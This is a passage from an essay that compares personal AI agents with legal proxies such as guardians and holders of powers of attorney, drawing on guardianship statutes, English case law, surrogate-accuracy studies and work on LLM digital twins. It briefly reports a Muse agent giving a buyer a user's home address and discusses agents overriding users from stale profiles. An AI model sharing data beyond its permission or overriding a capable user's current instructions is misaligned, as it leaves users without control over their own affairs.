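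Frolik and Whitton defend a limit on unreasonable decisions because guardianship exists to protect people who can't manage their own affairs, and because few people would agree to serve as guardians if they had to carry out ruinous wishes. They distinguish these cases from a capable adult's right to make a foolish decision. The limit therefore depends on incapacity, and an AI company couldn't use it to justify overruling a capable user's unwise decision.

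These laws also distinguish a reasonable decision from the best one. A farmer whose family has held the same land for four generations leaves instructions to sell it to his son when he can no longer live there. His guardian could earn him more each month by continuing to lease it out. Selling at a fair price is a reasonable way to follow his wishes, but a strict best-interest test would rule it out. An AI agent that overrode every instruction it could improve on would wrongly reject reasonable instructions in the same way.

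Circumstances can change even if the person's values don't. Frolik and Whitton imagine a woman who kept 90% of her retirement savings in her old employer's shares, which she called the "ideal" stock because of the high dividend. After she develops severe dementia, the company cuts the dividend by 70%, and her guardian sells half the shares to buy others that pay more. The guardian departs from her stated preference but follows her reason for it. A personal agent could do the same only if it had stored her reason, since a note such as "prefers to hold her old employer's shares" would lead it to keep them.

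In 2012, Whitton and Frolik reviewed the guardianship statutes of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands. Twenty-eight of the 52 had no general standard for guardians' decisions, and another six mentioned only the adult's best interest. The other 18 had some wording about the adult's wishes or values, but some of those required little more than consulting the adult.

At least four states have since enacted the newer uniform act. Maine had no standard in 2012, but the Maine Legislature's *Duties of guardian for adult* now contains the same rule as Kansas's. Justia's *Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023) shows that Washington, which had mentioned only best interest, has put the act into its code. Kansas, already one of the 18, replaced its older wording effective January 1, 2026, according to the Kansas Legislature's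 *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025). Idaho also had no standard, and its version takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

Once Idaho's law takes effect, these changes alone will bring the 2012 figures to 26 jurisdictions with no standard, five with only a best-interest standard and 21 with some wording about the adult's wishes. This is not a full recount. Utah, for example, also passed a guardianship reform in 2025, according to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *2025-2026 Right to Counsel in Guardianship Cases Overview* (2026).

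### How far a proxy may infer

A proxy can base "what the adult would decide" on something the person said or on a guess from how they lived. Whitton and Frolik sort the possibilities into five models and use an example to show why the choice of model matters. Millie, who is incapacitated, receives a letter from her local YWCA asking for $1,000 in honour of her late mother, a lifelong member. Millie was a member for ten years and once gave the YWCA $500. Three years ago she gave $1,000 to another charity, the United Way, in her mother's memory.

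Under strict substituted judgment, the guardian needs a direction from Millie or a wish she clearly expressed. She has given to the YWCA and she has given in her mother's memory, but she never expressed a wish to do both at once. The guardian may suspect that she would approve and still has to refuse. Under expanded substituted judgment, the guardian can also rely on her past actions, values and preferences, and can make the gift because it fits her conduct as a whole. Whitton and Frolik work through only these two models, but their definitions suggest what the others would allow:

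| Model | What the guardian relies on | Millie's $1,000 gift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict substituted judgment | Directions and expressed wishes | Refuse |
| Expanded substituted judgment | Past statements, actions, values and preferences | Make the gift |
| Strict best interest | Benefits and burdens for Millie alone | Probably refuse, since she gains little |
| Expanded best interest | The same, plus effects on others that a reasonable person would consider | Arguable |
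| Hybrid | Substituted judgment if there is evidence for it, otherwise best interest. In one version, the decision must also serve her best interest | Depends on the version and on how much evidence it requires |

The expanded model may well give the right answer here, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Millie is a past member of the YWCA, and the example doesn't explain why she left. Her ten years there would still count in favour of the gift if she moved away, but against it if she left after a quarrel, and her record would look the same in either case. She also chose another charity to honour her mother, although she already knew the YWCA well.

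A personal agent with access to Millie's inbox and bank account would face this problem many times a day. It would have far more records than a guardian, but most of them would also show only what she did, not why. Without her reasons, more records can make the agent more confident in its inferences without making them more accurate.

By contrast, a guardian under the strict model, who could follow only express wishes, would often lack guidance. People leave few instructions, and old ones may no longer reflect what they want. Whitton and Frolik cite a 2007 poll in which only 29% of people had completed a living will or named someone to make health decisions for them. The strict model does allow a little inference. A man named Jim once responded to his church's plan for a youth centre by saying, "You can count on me to do my part." His guardian may donate because Jim expressed the wish, even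 though he named no amount.

Whether a proxy starts from the person's wishes or their best interest also affects which options the proxy looks for. Betty, who is 90 and has emphysema and mild dementia, insists on staying in her remote cabin for the rest of her life. Her doctor has ordered oxygen, and the power often fails. Her daughter, acting on best interest alone, moves her to assisted living over her objections. A guardian who started from Betty's wish might buy a generator. Similarly, an agent asked for the cheapest flight can look for a cheap one with a tolerable connection before it looks at a more expensive one.

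### England and the UN convention

In England and Wales, anyone who decides for a person lacking capacity must act in that person's best interests. Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes and feelings, as far as these can reasonably be found out, and in particular any written statements from when the person had capacity. The decision-maker must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person, involve the person as far as practicable, and consult carers and others where appropriate.

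This sounds more paternalistic than the US uniform act, but the courts have narrowed the difference. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". Two years later, in *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B*, a judge refused to let doctors amputate the foot of a 73-year-old man who lacked capacity and firmly opposed the operation, although they expected him to die without it. The main difference is that in Kansas the guardian must follow their prediction unless the harm would be unreasonable, while in England the prediction is one of several considerations and the decision-maker chooses how much weight to give it.

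Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further towards following the person's own wishes. It recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, requires states to give them the support they need to use it, and calls for safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In a 2014 comment, the UN committee that monitors the convention said that if nobody can determine a person's will and preferences after significant efforts, the "best interpretation of will and preferences" should replace a judgment about best interests.

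On that reading, even a proxy who has to guess should guess what the person wants, not what would be good for them, and there is no general exception for unreasonable harm. The committee's comments don't bind states. Canada and Australia ratified the convention on the understanding that it still lets others decide for a person in some cases, and the United States has signed but not ratified it.

| Rule | Where the proxy starts | When something else takes over |
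| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform Power of Attorney Act, section 114 | Reasonable expectations the agent actually knows | Best interest, if the agent knows of none |
| US uniform guardianship act of 2017 | The decision the adult would make if able | Best interest, if the guardian can't tell or the decision would do unreasonable harm |
| Mental Capacity Act, section 4 | Best interests, with the person's wishes as a required consideration | Other considerations can outweigh the wishes |
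| Article 12, as the UN committee reads it | The person's will and preferences, with support to express them | The best interpretation of them, if significant efforts fail |

The committee's order of steps suits Dana, who can say what she wants. An agent should first make it easy for her to decide, and interpret her record only when it can't find out what she wants. It should treat that interpretation as provisional, because she can correct it the next day.

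### Safeguards against a proxy who takes over

A proxy can apply a good rule badly or stop listening, so the law adds other safeguards. In Kansas, a guardian must visit regularly, learn the adult's values and preferences, and involve the adult in decisions as far as reasonably feasible. Before moving the adult permanently to a nursing home, the guardian generally has to give 14 days' notice so the adult can object, unless a court or an approved plan has already authorised the move.

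The law also limits how much authority a proxy gets. A Kansas court can appoint a guardian only if there is clear and convincing evidence that nothing less restrictive would meet the adult's needs. The court must consider supported decision-making as one alternative. The Hawaii Legislature's *relating to the uniform guardianship, conservatorship, and other protective arrangements act* (2023), a bill based on the uniform act, defines this as help, from people the adult chooses, with understanding and communicating a decision that the adult still makes. If the adult needs help with only some matters, the order appointing a guardian must list the guardian's specific powers.

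A power of attorney that lets an agent do everything the principal could do still doesn't allow the agent to make gifts or change the beneficiary of an insurance policy unless the principal expressly grants those powers. A similar rule would have helped Matt Robb, the Toronto reviewer whose Muse agent gave a buyer his home address. Under that rule, choosing "Allow Always" for replies to messages wouldn't have given Muse permission to share his address.

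Unless the document provides otherwise, an agent with a power of attorney must record every receipt, payment and transaction made for the principal. If the principal asks to see the records, the agent has 30 days to provide them or explain in writing why they need more time. These records work well for detecting theft but are less useful for detecting drift, because they wouldn't show what the agent knew at the time.

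Courts can also review what guardians and agents do. In Kansas, the court reviews a guardian's plan at a hearing 90 days after the appointment, and the adult or anyone interested in their welfare can file a grievance. Under the Power of Attorney Act, relatives, carers and others can ask a court to review an agent's conduct. But the law protects a capable principal mainly by leaving them in charge, so the court must dismiss the case if the principal asks, unless the principal has lost the capacity to revoke the agent's authority.

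Revocation is the strongest of these safeguards, but under the Act a principal is still bound by what an agent does in good faith before learning that the power has ended. According to the official comment, a power of attorney also doesn't become "stale" merely because time has passed, so an old document can give full power to someone whose understanding of the principal is years out of date. In Kansas, guardians must also tell the court at once if the adult becomes able to exercise rights that the court had removed.

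Statutory safeguards may fail in practice. *US Laws Relating to Decision-Making on Behalf of P*, a book chapter on guardianship, finds that almost no states require guardians to consult the person about their values after the appointment. It also describes little judicial oversight and widespread neglect and fraud. Kansas's new law addresses the lack of such a requirement, but courts still need the time and staff to enforce it.

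### When the principal can still answer

The analogy with guardianship is weakest on the most important point, which is whether the person can still make their own choices. Substituted judgment is a way to respect someone's choices when they can no longer make them. Most users of personal agents can make their own choices, so an agent doesn't need to predict an answer it could easily get by asking.

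Guardians often have to ask the person what they want, even when the answer may be unreliable. Whitton and Frolik describe Cally, who is 77, has early dementia and used to take her granddaughter on cruises. When the granddaughter proposes another cruise, for a total of $14,000, the guardian asks Cally whether she wants to go. Cally is confused about other things but clear about this, and her answer fits what she did before, so the guardian may pay. If Cally's answer counts, there seems to be little reason for an agent to discount a clear answer from an unimpaired user.

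Section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act presumes that adults have capacity and bars anyone from treating a person as unable to decide merely because the decision is unwise. Under that principle, a rich Alex who wants the $91 flight doesn't have to show that the saving is worth the discomfort.

The Power of Attorney Act also counts people as incapacitated if they are missing, in detention, or outside the United States and unable to return, even if they can still make decisions. A personal agent's user is more often unreachable because they are asleep or on a plane. Suppose an airline cancels Alex's connecting flight while Alex is in the air, and two seats remain on the next one. The agent can't ask, and Alex could lose the seat if it waits, so it should book the flight it thinks Alex would choose and tell Alex when the plane lands.

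Section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act requires the decision-maker to consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when. If the person will soon be able to decide, that is a reason to put off any decision that can wait. Similarly, an agent making plans for lunch tomorrow can usually wait for the person to answer.

An agent doesn't have to ask about everything, because a capable principal can hand over a whole class of decisions in advance. If Dana tells her agent to pick her lunches without checking, it is following her instruction when it predicts what she would like. It must still follow any later instructions she gives. Once she writes "vegetarian from now on", it can choose only among vegetarian dishes.

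Guardianship law is a closer match for some users. People with dementia may use personal agents, and an agent can't reliably tell confusion from a change of mind. If a user's requests suddenly become strange, an agent that follows them could help someone defraud the user, while one that overrides them acts as a guardian that no court appointed. Pausing and contacting a person the user has already named would reduce both risks, though it would reveal some of the user's private affairs.

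### Whether software can owe these duties

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship between persons in which the agent agrees to act for the principal under the principal's control. An official comment excludes computer programs, which it treats as instruments of the people who use them. A program can't agree to act for someone, own money to pay damages, or lose a professional licence.

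Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin raise another obstacle in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). Much of the law depends on what someone intended, and they argue that current AI systems don't have intentions as people do. The duty of good faith, which the Power of Attorney Act defines as "honesty in fact", is hard to apply to a system whose honesty is in dispute. They propose judging AI systems by objective standards of conduct and holding the people and companies behind them responsible. Dana would then need to show only that a reasonable agent with her message would have ordered something else, not why her agent ordered meat.

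In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argue that the law could treat artificial agents as the legal agents of their users. This would make it easier to explain how a program can bind its user to a contract, but it wouldn't by itself give the user anyone to sue when the program misinterprets what they want.

Noam Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that agency law and the economics of delegation help identify what can go wrong, such as an agent that knows more than its principal, has wide discretion, or serves someone else's interests. But he doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement will work on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret. He concludes that AI agents need new technical and legal infrastructure to make their actions visible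 and settle who is liable. The safeguards in guardianship law support his doubts. A Kansas court choosing a guardian must consider how many other people the candidate serves, particularly if there are more than 15, while an AI company may run agents for millions.

In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), Mark Riedl and Deven Desai consider what computer scientists could learn from the law, since both fields have to deal with incomplete instructions. Lawyers use implied authority, which covers the steps an agent may take to carry out a task even though the principal never mentioned them. Under the *Restatement*, this authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words and aims when it acts. The test works well for an instruction like "cheapest flight", which a reasonable agent wouldn't take to mean business class. It also favours current information, because an agent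 that ignores this morning's message doesn't reasonably understand what its principal wants today.

Riedl and Desai find that computer science has paid much less attention to loyalty and to the outsiders an agent deals with, such as Robb's buyer. An agent could have understood Robb perfectly and still owed the buyer some honesty about who was writing.

Another group of proposals puts the duties on the company. Balkin argued in 2016 that businesses holding sensitive data about people should count as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty like those of doctors and lawyers. Richard Whitt has developed the related idea of a digital fiduciary, an intermediary that voluntarily takes on such duties and manages a client's data and AI tools for them. Under either approach, users could hold someone responsible, and whether software can be loyal would matter much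 less.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's version in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), arguing that a company that earns money from its users' data can't easily be loyal to both those users and its shareholders. Personal agents can raise the same conflict, as Meta's plan to take a cut of Muse's transactions suggests. Guardianship law tends to discourage such arrangements. Kansas bars anyone who provides paid services to an adult from becoming their guardian, unless a court finds clear and convincing evidence that this person is the best qualified and that the appointment serves the adult's interest. Whitt's intermediary might avoid the conflict if its clients were willing to pay for it directly.

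But loyalty alone wouldn't stop drift. Dana's agent could serve only her interests and still order chicken because its information about her is out of date. Two other duties in agency law are more relevant to her case, the duty to act with care and the duty to follow lawful instructions. A company could breach both without profiting from her order. If it owed her these duties, it would have to keep its information about her reasonably current and make sure her instructions reached the part of the system that places the order.

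## How well proxies predict the people they act for

Substituted judgment assumes that a proxy can work out what the person would have decided. Medical researchers have tested this assumption for decades, because doctors often have to ask relatives whether an unconscious patient would want treatment.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) describe their systematic review of 16 such studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake. Patients said whether they would want doctors to try to revive them if their heart stopped, and each proxy separately predicted the patient's answer. Across 151 scenarios and 19,526 paired responses, the proxies were right about 68% of the time, compared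 with about 50% for a coin toss.

The patients in these studies could still decide for themselves, since nobody can ask a patient in a coma. The studies therefore measure how well proxies predict answers to hypothetical questions, which may differ from what the patient would want in the real situation. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that proxies making real decisions are right less than 68% of the time, because they have to take in medical facts while frightened and grieving.

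### Why high agreement can mean little

A proxy can often be right just by guessing what most people want. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom was there for a stroke, and the companion each had named as proxy. The patients made four choices about their care if they had a stroke, and the proxies then went through the same scenarios. The proxies agreed with the patients 76.5% of the time.

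The first choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment:

| | Patient wants the drug | Patient refuses it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proxy chooses the drug | 191 | 4 | 195 |
| Proxy refuses it | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 195 | 5 | 200 |

They agreed in 192 of 200 cases, or 96%. But nearly everyone wanted the drug, so the proxies would have agreed with the patients almost as often if someone had shuffled their answers and dealt them out at random. Both would have chosen the drug in 97.5% × 97.5% of cases and both would have refused it in 2.5% × 2.5%, which adds up to 95.1%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for improvement the proxies achieved:

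$$\kappa = \frac{\text{actual agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The other three choices had even lower scores. The last column below shows how often the proxies would have been right if they had all given the answer that most patients gave:

| Choice | Actual agreement | Kappa | Agreement if every proxy gave the majority answer |
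| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug or no treatment | 96% | 0.18 | 97.5% |
| Drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 0.07 | 90.5% |
| Drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 0.11 | 78.5% |
| Drug or a trial that favours whichever treatment is doing better | 49% | −0.02 | 58% |

Over all four choices, the majority answer would have been right 81% of the time, so the proxies would have done better if they had always given the majority answer instead of relying on what they knew about the patient.

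Kappa can understate agreement, though, because when almost everyone gives the same answer, a few disagreements are enough to push it close to zero. Bryant and colleagues call this the kappa paradox and also report AC1, a measure designed to handle it. AC1 was 0.96 for the first choice and 0.63 for the third. On the fourth choice, the proxies did no better than chance by either measure.

In the first three scenarios, patients went against the majority 67 times, and their proxies predicted 12 of those choices correctly. Knowing someone personally should help most with these unusual wishes, since anyone can guess what most people want. The proxies were fairly sure of their answers even on the fourth choice, rating their certainty at 7.5 out of 10 on average.

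A larger Swiss study, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It compared what 667 people aged 50 and over believed about their partners' wishes with what the partners said. People were most accurate, at 81% correct, about whether their partner would forgo life-prolonging treatment if the partner was unlikely to recover mental capacity. But about 95% of the participants wanted to forgo it, so giving that answer for everyone would have been more accurate.

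### Seeing oneself in the other person

One explanation for these errors is projection, in which proxies attribute their own preferences to the person they are deciding for. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard* (Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney, 2019) asked 153 people in relationships to imagine an illness that would be fatal without a gruelling treatment. The chance of full recovery ranged from 90% to 10%, and if the treatment failed, the patient would be left bedbound or unaware. Participants decided for themselves and for their partner, and predicted what their partner would choose.

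On average, participants' predictions of their partners' choices were almost the same as their own choices. They may have been projecting their own preferences, but couples may also have similar preferences, and the researchers never asked the partners what they would choose.

The participants then accepted treatment for their partner at a chance of success about five percentage points below the lowest they had predicted the partner would accept. Their own preferences also affected these choices, even after the researchers accounted for the predictions. So a proxy can have an accurate picture of someone and still not act on it, like the agent that had stored a user's peanut allergy but recommended pad thai with peanuts.

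Tunney and Ziegler (2015), in *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads*, found that projection is only part of the explanation. They asked 22 older couples to put a value on various health benefits and lifestyle items, and to predict their partner's valuations. The predictions correlated with the predictor's own answers at 0.42 for health and 0.45 for lifestyle, and with the partner's answers at 0.39 and 0.33. After they controlled for the predictor's own answers, the correlation with the partner's answers was still about 0.25.

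The couples therefore knew something beyond their own tastes, but it may have been what people in general value rather than what their partners value. In a second experiment, young adults who barely knew one another could also predict each other's valuations. Among the older couples, those who had been together longest relied more on their own tastes when they predicted the value of lifestyle items. This is reasonable when partners share tastes, but it leads to errors where they differ.

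### Talking about it beforehand

In the studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed, proxies whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin whom state law would have assigned. Having patients and proxies discuss what the patient would want did not improve accuracy either.

Later evidence is mixed. Meier and colleagues cite several studies in which planning ahead made no difference, a couple in which it helped, and one in which proxies who reported more family conflict were less accurate. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (2022), Howard, Rivlin and colleagues conclude that nobody has found a method that reliably works.

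Conversations about end-of-life wishes seem to make proxies more confident. In Batteux and colleagues' study, people who had discussed the end of life with their partner felt they knew the partner's wishes better, and those who felt this were surer they had decided correctly. But the discussion made no difference to how closely people followed their own predictions of what their partner would want.

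More than 80% of the Swiss participants said they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On 11 questions with a four-point scale, they matched their partner's answer exactly 5.1 times on average. Confidence only weakly predicted accuracy. Those who said they knew their partner's general wishes "very well" got about 0.7 more answers right than those who said they didn't know them well.

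One reason may be that people talk in generalities. A daughter who has heard her father say "I don't want to be kept alive by machines" can't tell from that whether he would accept a ventilator for four days to get over pneumonia.

### How proxies say they decide

Whitton and Frolik surveyed 60 guardians about what influenced their decisions. On a five-point scale, guardians gave nearly top marks to both what the person would want and what they thought was best for the person, which suggests that few of them follow a single legal standard. Relatives and other guardians differed much more in how they worked out what the person would want. For decisions about money and property, they answered:

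| | Relatives | Other guardians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight given to what the person would want (out of 5) | 4.71 | 4.54 |
| Weight given to what the guardian would want in the person's place (out of 5) | 4.52 | 2.38 |
| Used current conversations with the person | 51% | 86% |
| Used the person's earlier written directions | 14% | 57% |
| Used what others said about the person | 29% | 86% |

The guardians who had known the person longest were the least likely to ask. Almost none of the others had known the person before being appointed, so they had to look for evidence. The survey didn't measure accuracy, so the others' decisions may not have been any better. Some relatives may also have had no written directions to consult.

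This was a small, exploratory survey. Volunteer lawyers sent out most of the questionnaires, about half the recipients replied, and 41 of the 60 respondents were in Indiana.

Proxies' accounts of how they decide can also be unreliable. Whitton and Frolik describe interviews with 30 relatives of people with advanced dementia. Of these relatives, 43% said they chose what the patient would have wanted, but after follow-up questions, the interviewers concluded that only 7% relied on that alone. In another study of 50 proxies for chronically ill veterans, 66% planned to rely on conversations with the patient, but those conversations had often been vague. Others expected to "just know" what to do because they believed they shared the patient's values.

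### Predicting from people like the patient

If proxies mostly know what people in general want, a computer could learn the same thing from surveys. Shalowitz and colleagues tried this with a crude rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. In the scenarios where they could test it, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the proxies 78.4%. Both did better than the 68% that proxies scored overall, probably because these scenarios were easier.

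The proxies knew something about each patient, but they were right no more often than the rule, which used no information about any particular patient. The rule gave every patient in a scenario the same answer, so its kappa within any one scenario would be exactly zero.

According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a fuller version in 2014, called a patient preference predictor. It would use large surveys to estimate what people of the patient's age, religion, education and other traits would choose. That should improve average accuracy, but the predictor would still be wrong about people whose preferences differ from their group's. If 90% of people like the patient would refuse antibiotics, a predictor that goes with the majority gets the other 10% wrong.

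Critics also object to the method itself, arguing that a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values, not statistics about people of the same race or income (summarised in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*). *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes to meet this objection with a language model trained further on the patient's own digital records, such as social media posts. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (Ahmad, 2025) reports that hospitals were not yet using any AI system of this general kind.

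### An agent that learns from five decisions

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) built a simple AI proxy for advance care planning, in which people set out their wishes for future medical care. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, told an agent running GPT-4o about their daily priorities, their goals for care, and how much pain or expense they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios. In each, they first decided whether they would want CPR, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons. Their feedback went into the agent's next prompt.

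The paper's headline result is 86.7% agreement for the agent, compared with 68% for human proxies. But the agent's figure counts how often people said they agreed after reading its reasons. In 9 of the 75 decisions, they had first chosen the opposite. The agent matched their original choice in 56 decisions, or 75%.

Even that is hard to interpret, because from the second scenario on, the agent knew what the person had just decided. According to the choices listed in the paper, it matched 44 of the 60 decisions in those scenarios. Repeating each person's previous answer would have matched 43.

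The nine reversals could mean that the agent helped people think, or that a fluent explanation persuaded them. Either way, an agent's accuracy is hard to measure if its answer can change the person's. This test could detect such changes because it collected each person's choice first, but a record of a user's approvals of their personal agent would not show them.

### Digital twins

Researchers have tested individual prediction on a larger scale with digital twins, which are language models that answer questions as a particular real person would. The early results looked good. One public dataset has twins of more than 2,000 Americans, each built from the person's answers to over 500 questions. The twins were about 72% accurate on questions held back for testing. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the usual correction is to divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own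 consistency when asked again two weeks later, as *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains. That raised the score to 88%, which implies that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. A similar correction would also raise the human proxies' 68%.

Neither figure shows how much the twins knew about the individual. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms and misinformation, and had their twins answer the same questions. An answer that missed by one point on a seven-point scale scored 0.83. The researchers also varied how much the model knew:

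| What the model knew about the person | Average accuracy | Average correlation with the person's answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The full twins beat random answers by 0.119, while a model that knew nothing about the person did so by 0.105. Giving the model hundreds of a person's answers made it barely more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts. The answers did help it tell people apart, as the correlations show, but a correlation of 0.20 is still low.

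These results come from survey questions on new subjects, so an agent may still be able to learn a routine. A record of sixty lunches is much better evidence about the next lunch than a personality test is about attitudes to hiring software. The twins' weakness matters more when a user wants something their history doesn't cover.

### Errors that lean towards the average

Human proxies err towards their own views, and language models' errors are skewed too. Peng and colleagues found that their twins' answers varied less than people's did and relied on stereotypes. They also found that the twins had ideological biases and were more rational than real people. The twins' average answers differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Merely leaning towards the average person would have left those averages about right, so the model's own tendencies must have played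 a part.

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had each model fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the person who wrote them. They compared the results with answers drawn from the general population's scores and with the models' answers without any posts. Reading the posts did not consistently make the answers more accurate, and neither did reading more of them. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait. For people with very high or very low scores, they often stayed close to the middle, or did well at one end of the scale and badly at the other, as a model would if it answered much the same way for everyone.

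Given someone's actual personality scores instead of their posts, GPT-4 was the best of the four models at turning them into consistent answers. This suggests that much of its difficulty was in working out someone's personality from their writing. All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be better at this.

Leaning towards the average is sensible when there is little evidence about a person, because it produces the fewest errors overall, but those errors fall on unusual people. An agent that assumes wealthy travellers want comfort will be right about many of them but wrong about Alex, who wants the $91 flight. Human proxies do similar damage when they project their own tastes, but a daughter who does this affects only her own parents, while a habit built into a widely used model could push millions of users in the same direction.

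### A correct guess is not permission

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgment combines a factual question, what the patient would have decided, with the moral claim that others should act on the answer. Even an agent that could predict its user's choices perfectly would settle only the factual question. Ahmad warns of cases in which "algorithmic confidence is mistaken for ethical authority".

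*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* links the moral claim to respect for the autonomy the patient used to have. That doesn't justify guessing when a user can still answer. If a friend takes your car without asking, they don't have your permission, even if they correctly guessed that you would have said yes.

People also disagree about who should decide whether to use a prediction. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult, and 21 of them supported the idea of a preference predictor if it made proxies more accurate. The overwhelming majority also thought the proxy should decide whether and how to use it. Earlier research had found that most patients cared more about getting the treatment they would have chosen than about sparing their family stress, so many might want their proxy to follow an accurate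 predictor. The interviewees were a convenience sample from four hospitals in US cities, and the tool they discussed didn't exist yet.

Shalowitz and colleagues suggest that people could record in advance whether they want a relative or a predictor to decide for them. Patients who chose the predictor would then have consented to its use, even when its prediction was wrong.

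## Whether an agent should answer to the earlier or the later self

A person who agrees in advance to let a predictor decide for them may want something else when the time comes. Usually the later wish should win, and an agent that followed its user's current preferences would avoid most drift, but that rule doesn't settle every case. Suppose Dana has eaten no meat for a year, and at 11 p.m. one Friday she tells her agent to order a cheeseburger. She may have thought about it for weeks and decided to eat meat again. She may just want one now and feel differently in the morning. She may be drunk or feverish. Or she may have asked the agent in January to refuse this request.

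If a user tells her agent "vegetarian from now on" and later asks for a burger, the agent should order it, whether she has changed her mind or just fancies one. Her earlier statement was an instruction, and a later instruction can replace it, even if only for one night. But the agent shouldn't conclude from one burger that she has given up being vegetarian. It is harder to say what the agent should do if her judgement is impaired, or if she told it beforehand not to listen to her.

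### The Russian's promise

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. In middle age, with his ideals gone, he asks her to revoke the document and tells her that he releases her from the promise.

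The case for holding him to it starts from what he told his wife when he was young. He said that his ideals were essential to him, and that if he lost them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In Parfit's version, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the young man calls the older one his "corrupted later self". Parfit holds that what matters in a person's survival is psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and lasting character traits. These can be strong or weak, so it can make sense to describe someone who has changed a great deal as a later self. The wife may then believe that she made her promise to the young man and that the middle-aged one can't release her from it. It would be like a promise made to a friend, now dead, to help his children.

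Parfit needs this unusual idea because the ordinary reasons for ignoring a change of mind don't apply. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg, your friend can refuse you later because addiction clouds your judgement. Odysseus's crew could ignore his pleas to be untied from the mast because the Sirens' song put him under extraordinary temptation. But most people think that anyone of sound mind can release others from a promise, whatever its wording. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later contrary order. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat.

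*Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989) argues for releasing the wife from her promise. If the older man is so different that he can't release her, then the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. The wife will also have changed, so her younger self's promise may no longer bind her. And the husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories and traits, so he still has at least some right to release her. Beck adds that if a change of ideals is like a death, the woman is now a widow, but the document requires a wife's consent.

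The point about the inheritance is hard to answer. If the young man could sign the document because the law treats him and the older man as one owner, then that same owner is now asking for his land back.

Parfit claims only that the wife could plausibly see herself as bound by her promise. She has better grounds than an agent would, because she knew the young man well and he asked her for the promise. An agent that decided its user had become a different person would be relying on its own profile of the user, and acting on an outdated profile could look like loyalty to an earlier self. An agent that kept ordering chicken after Dana gave up meat could claim it was serving the earlier Dana.

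### Wishes from before dementia

Dementia raises the same question, with less doubt that the person has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, by Agnieszka Jaworska, describes a patient who identifies deeply with her intellect and writes that she doesn't want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. Once she has dementia, she no longer cares about her intellect, but she enjoys gardening and music and may still have close relationships.

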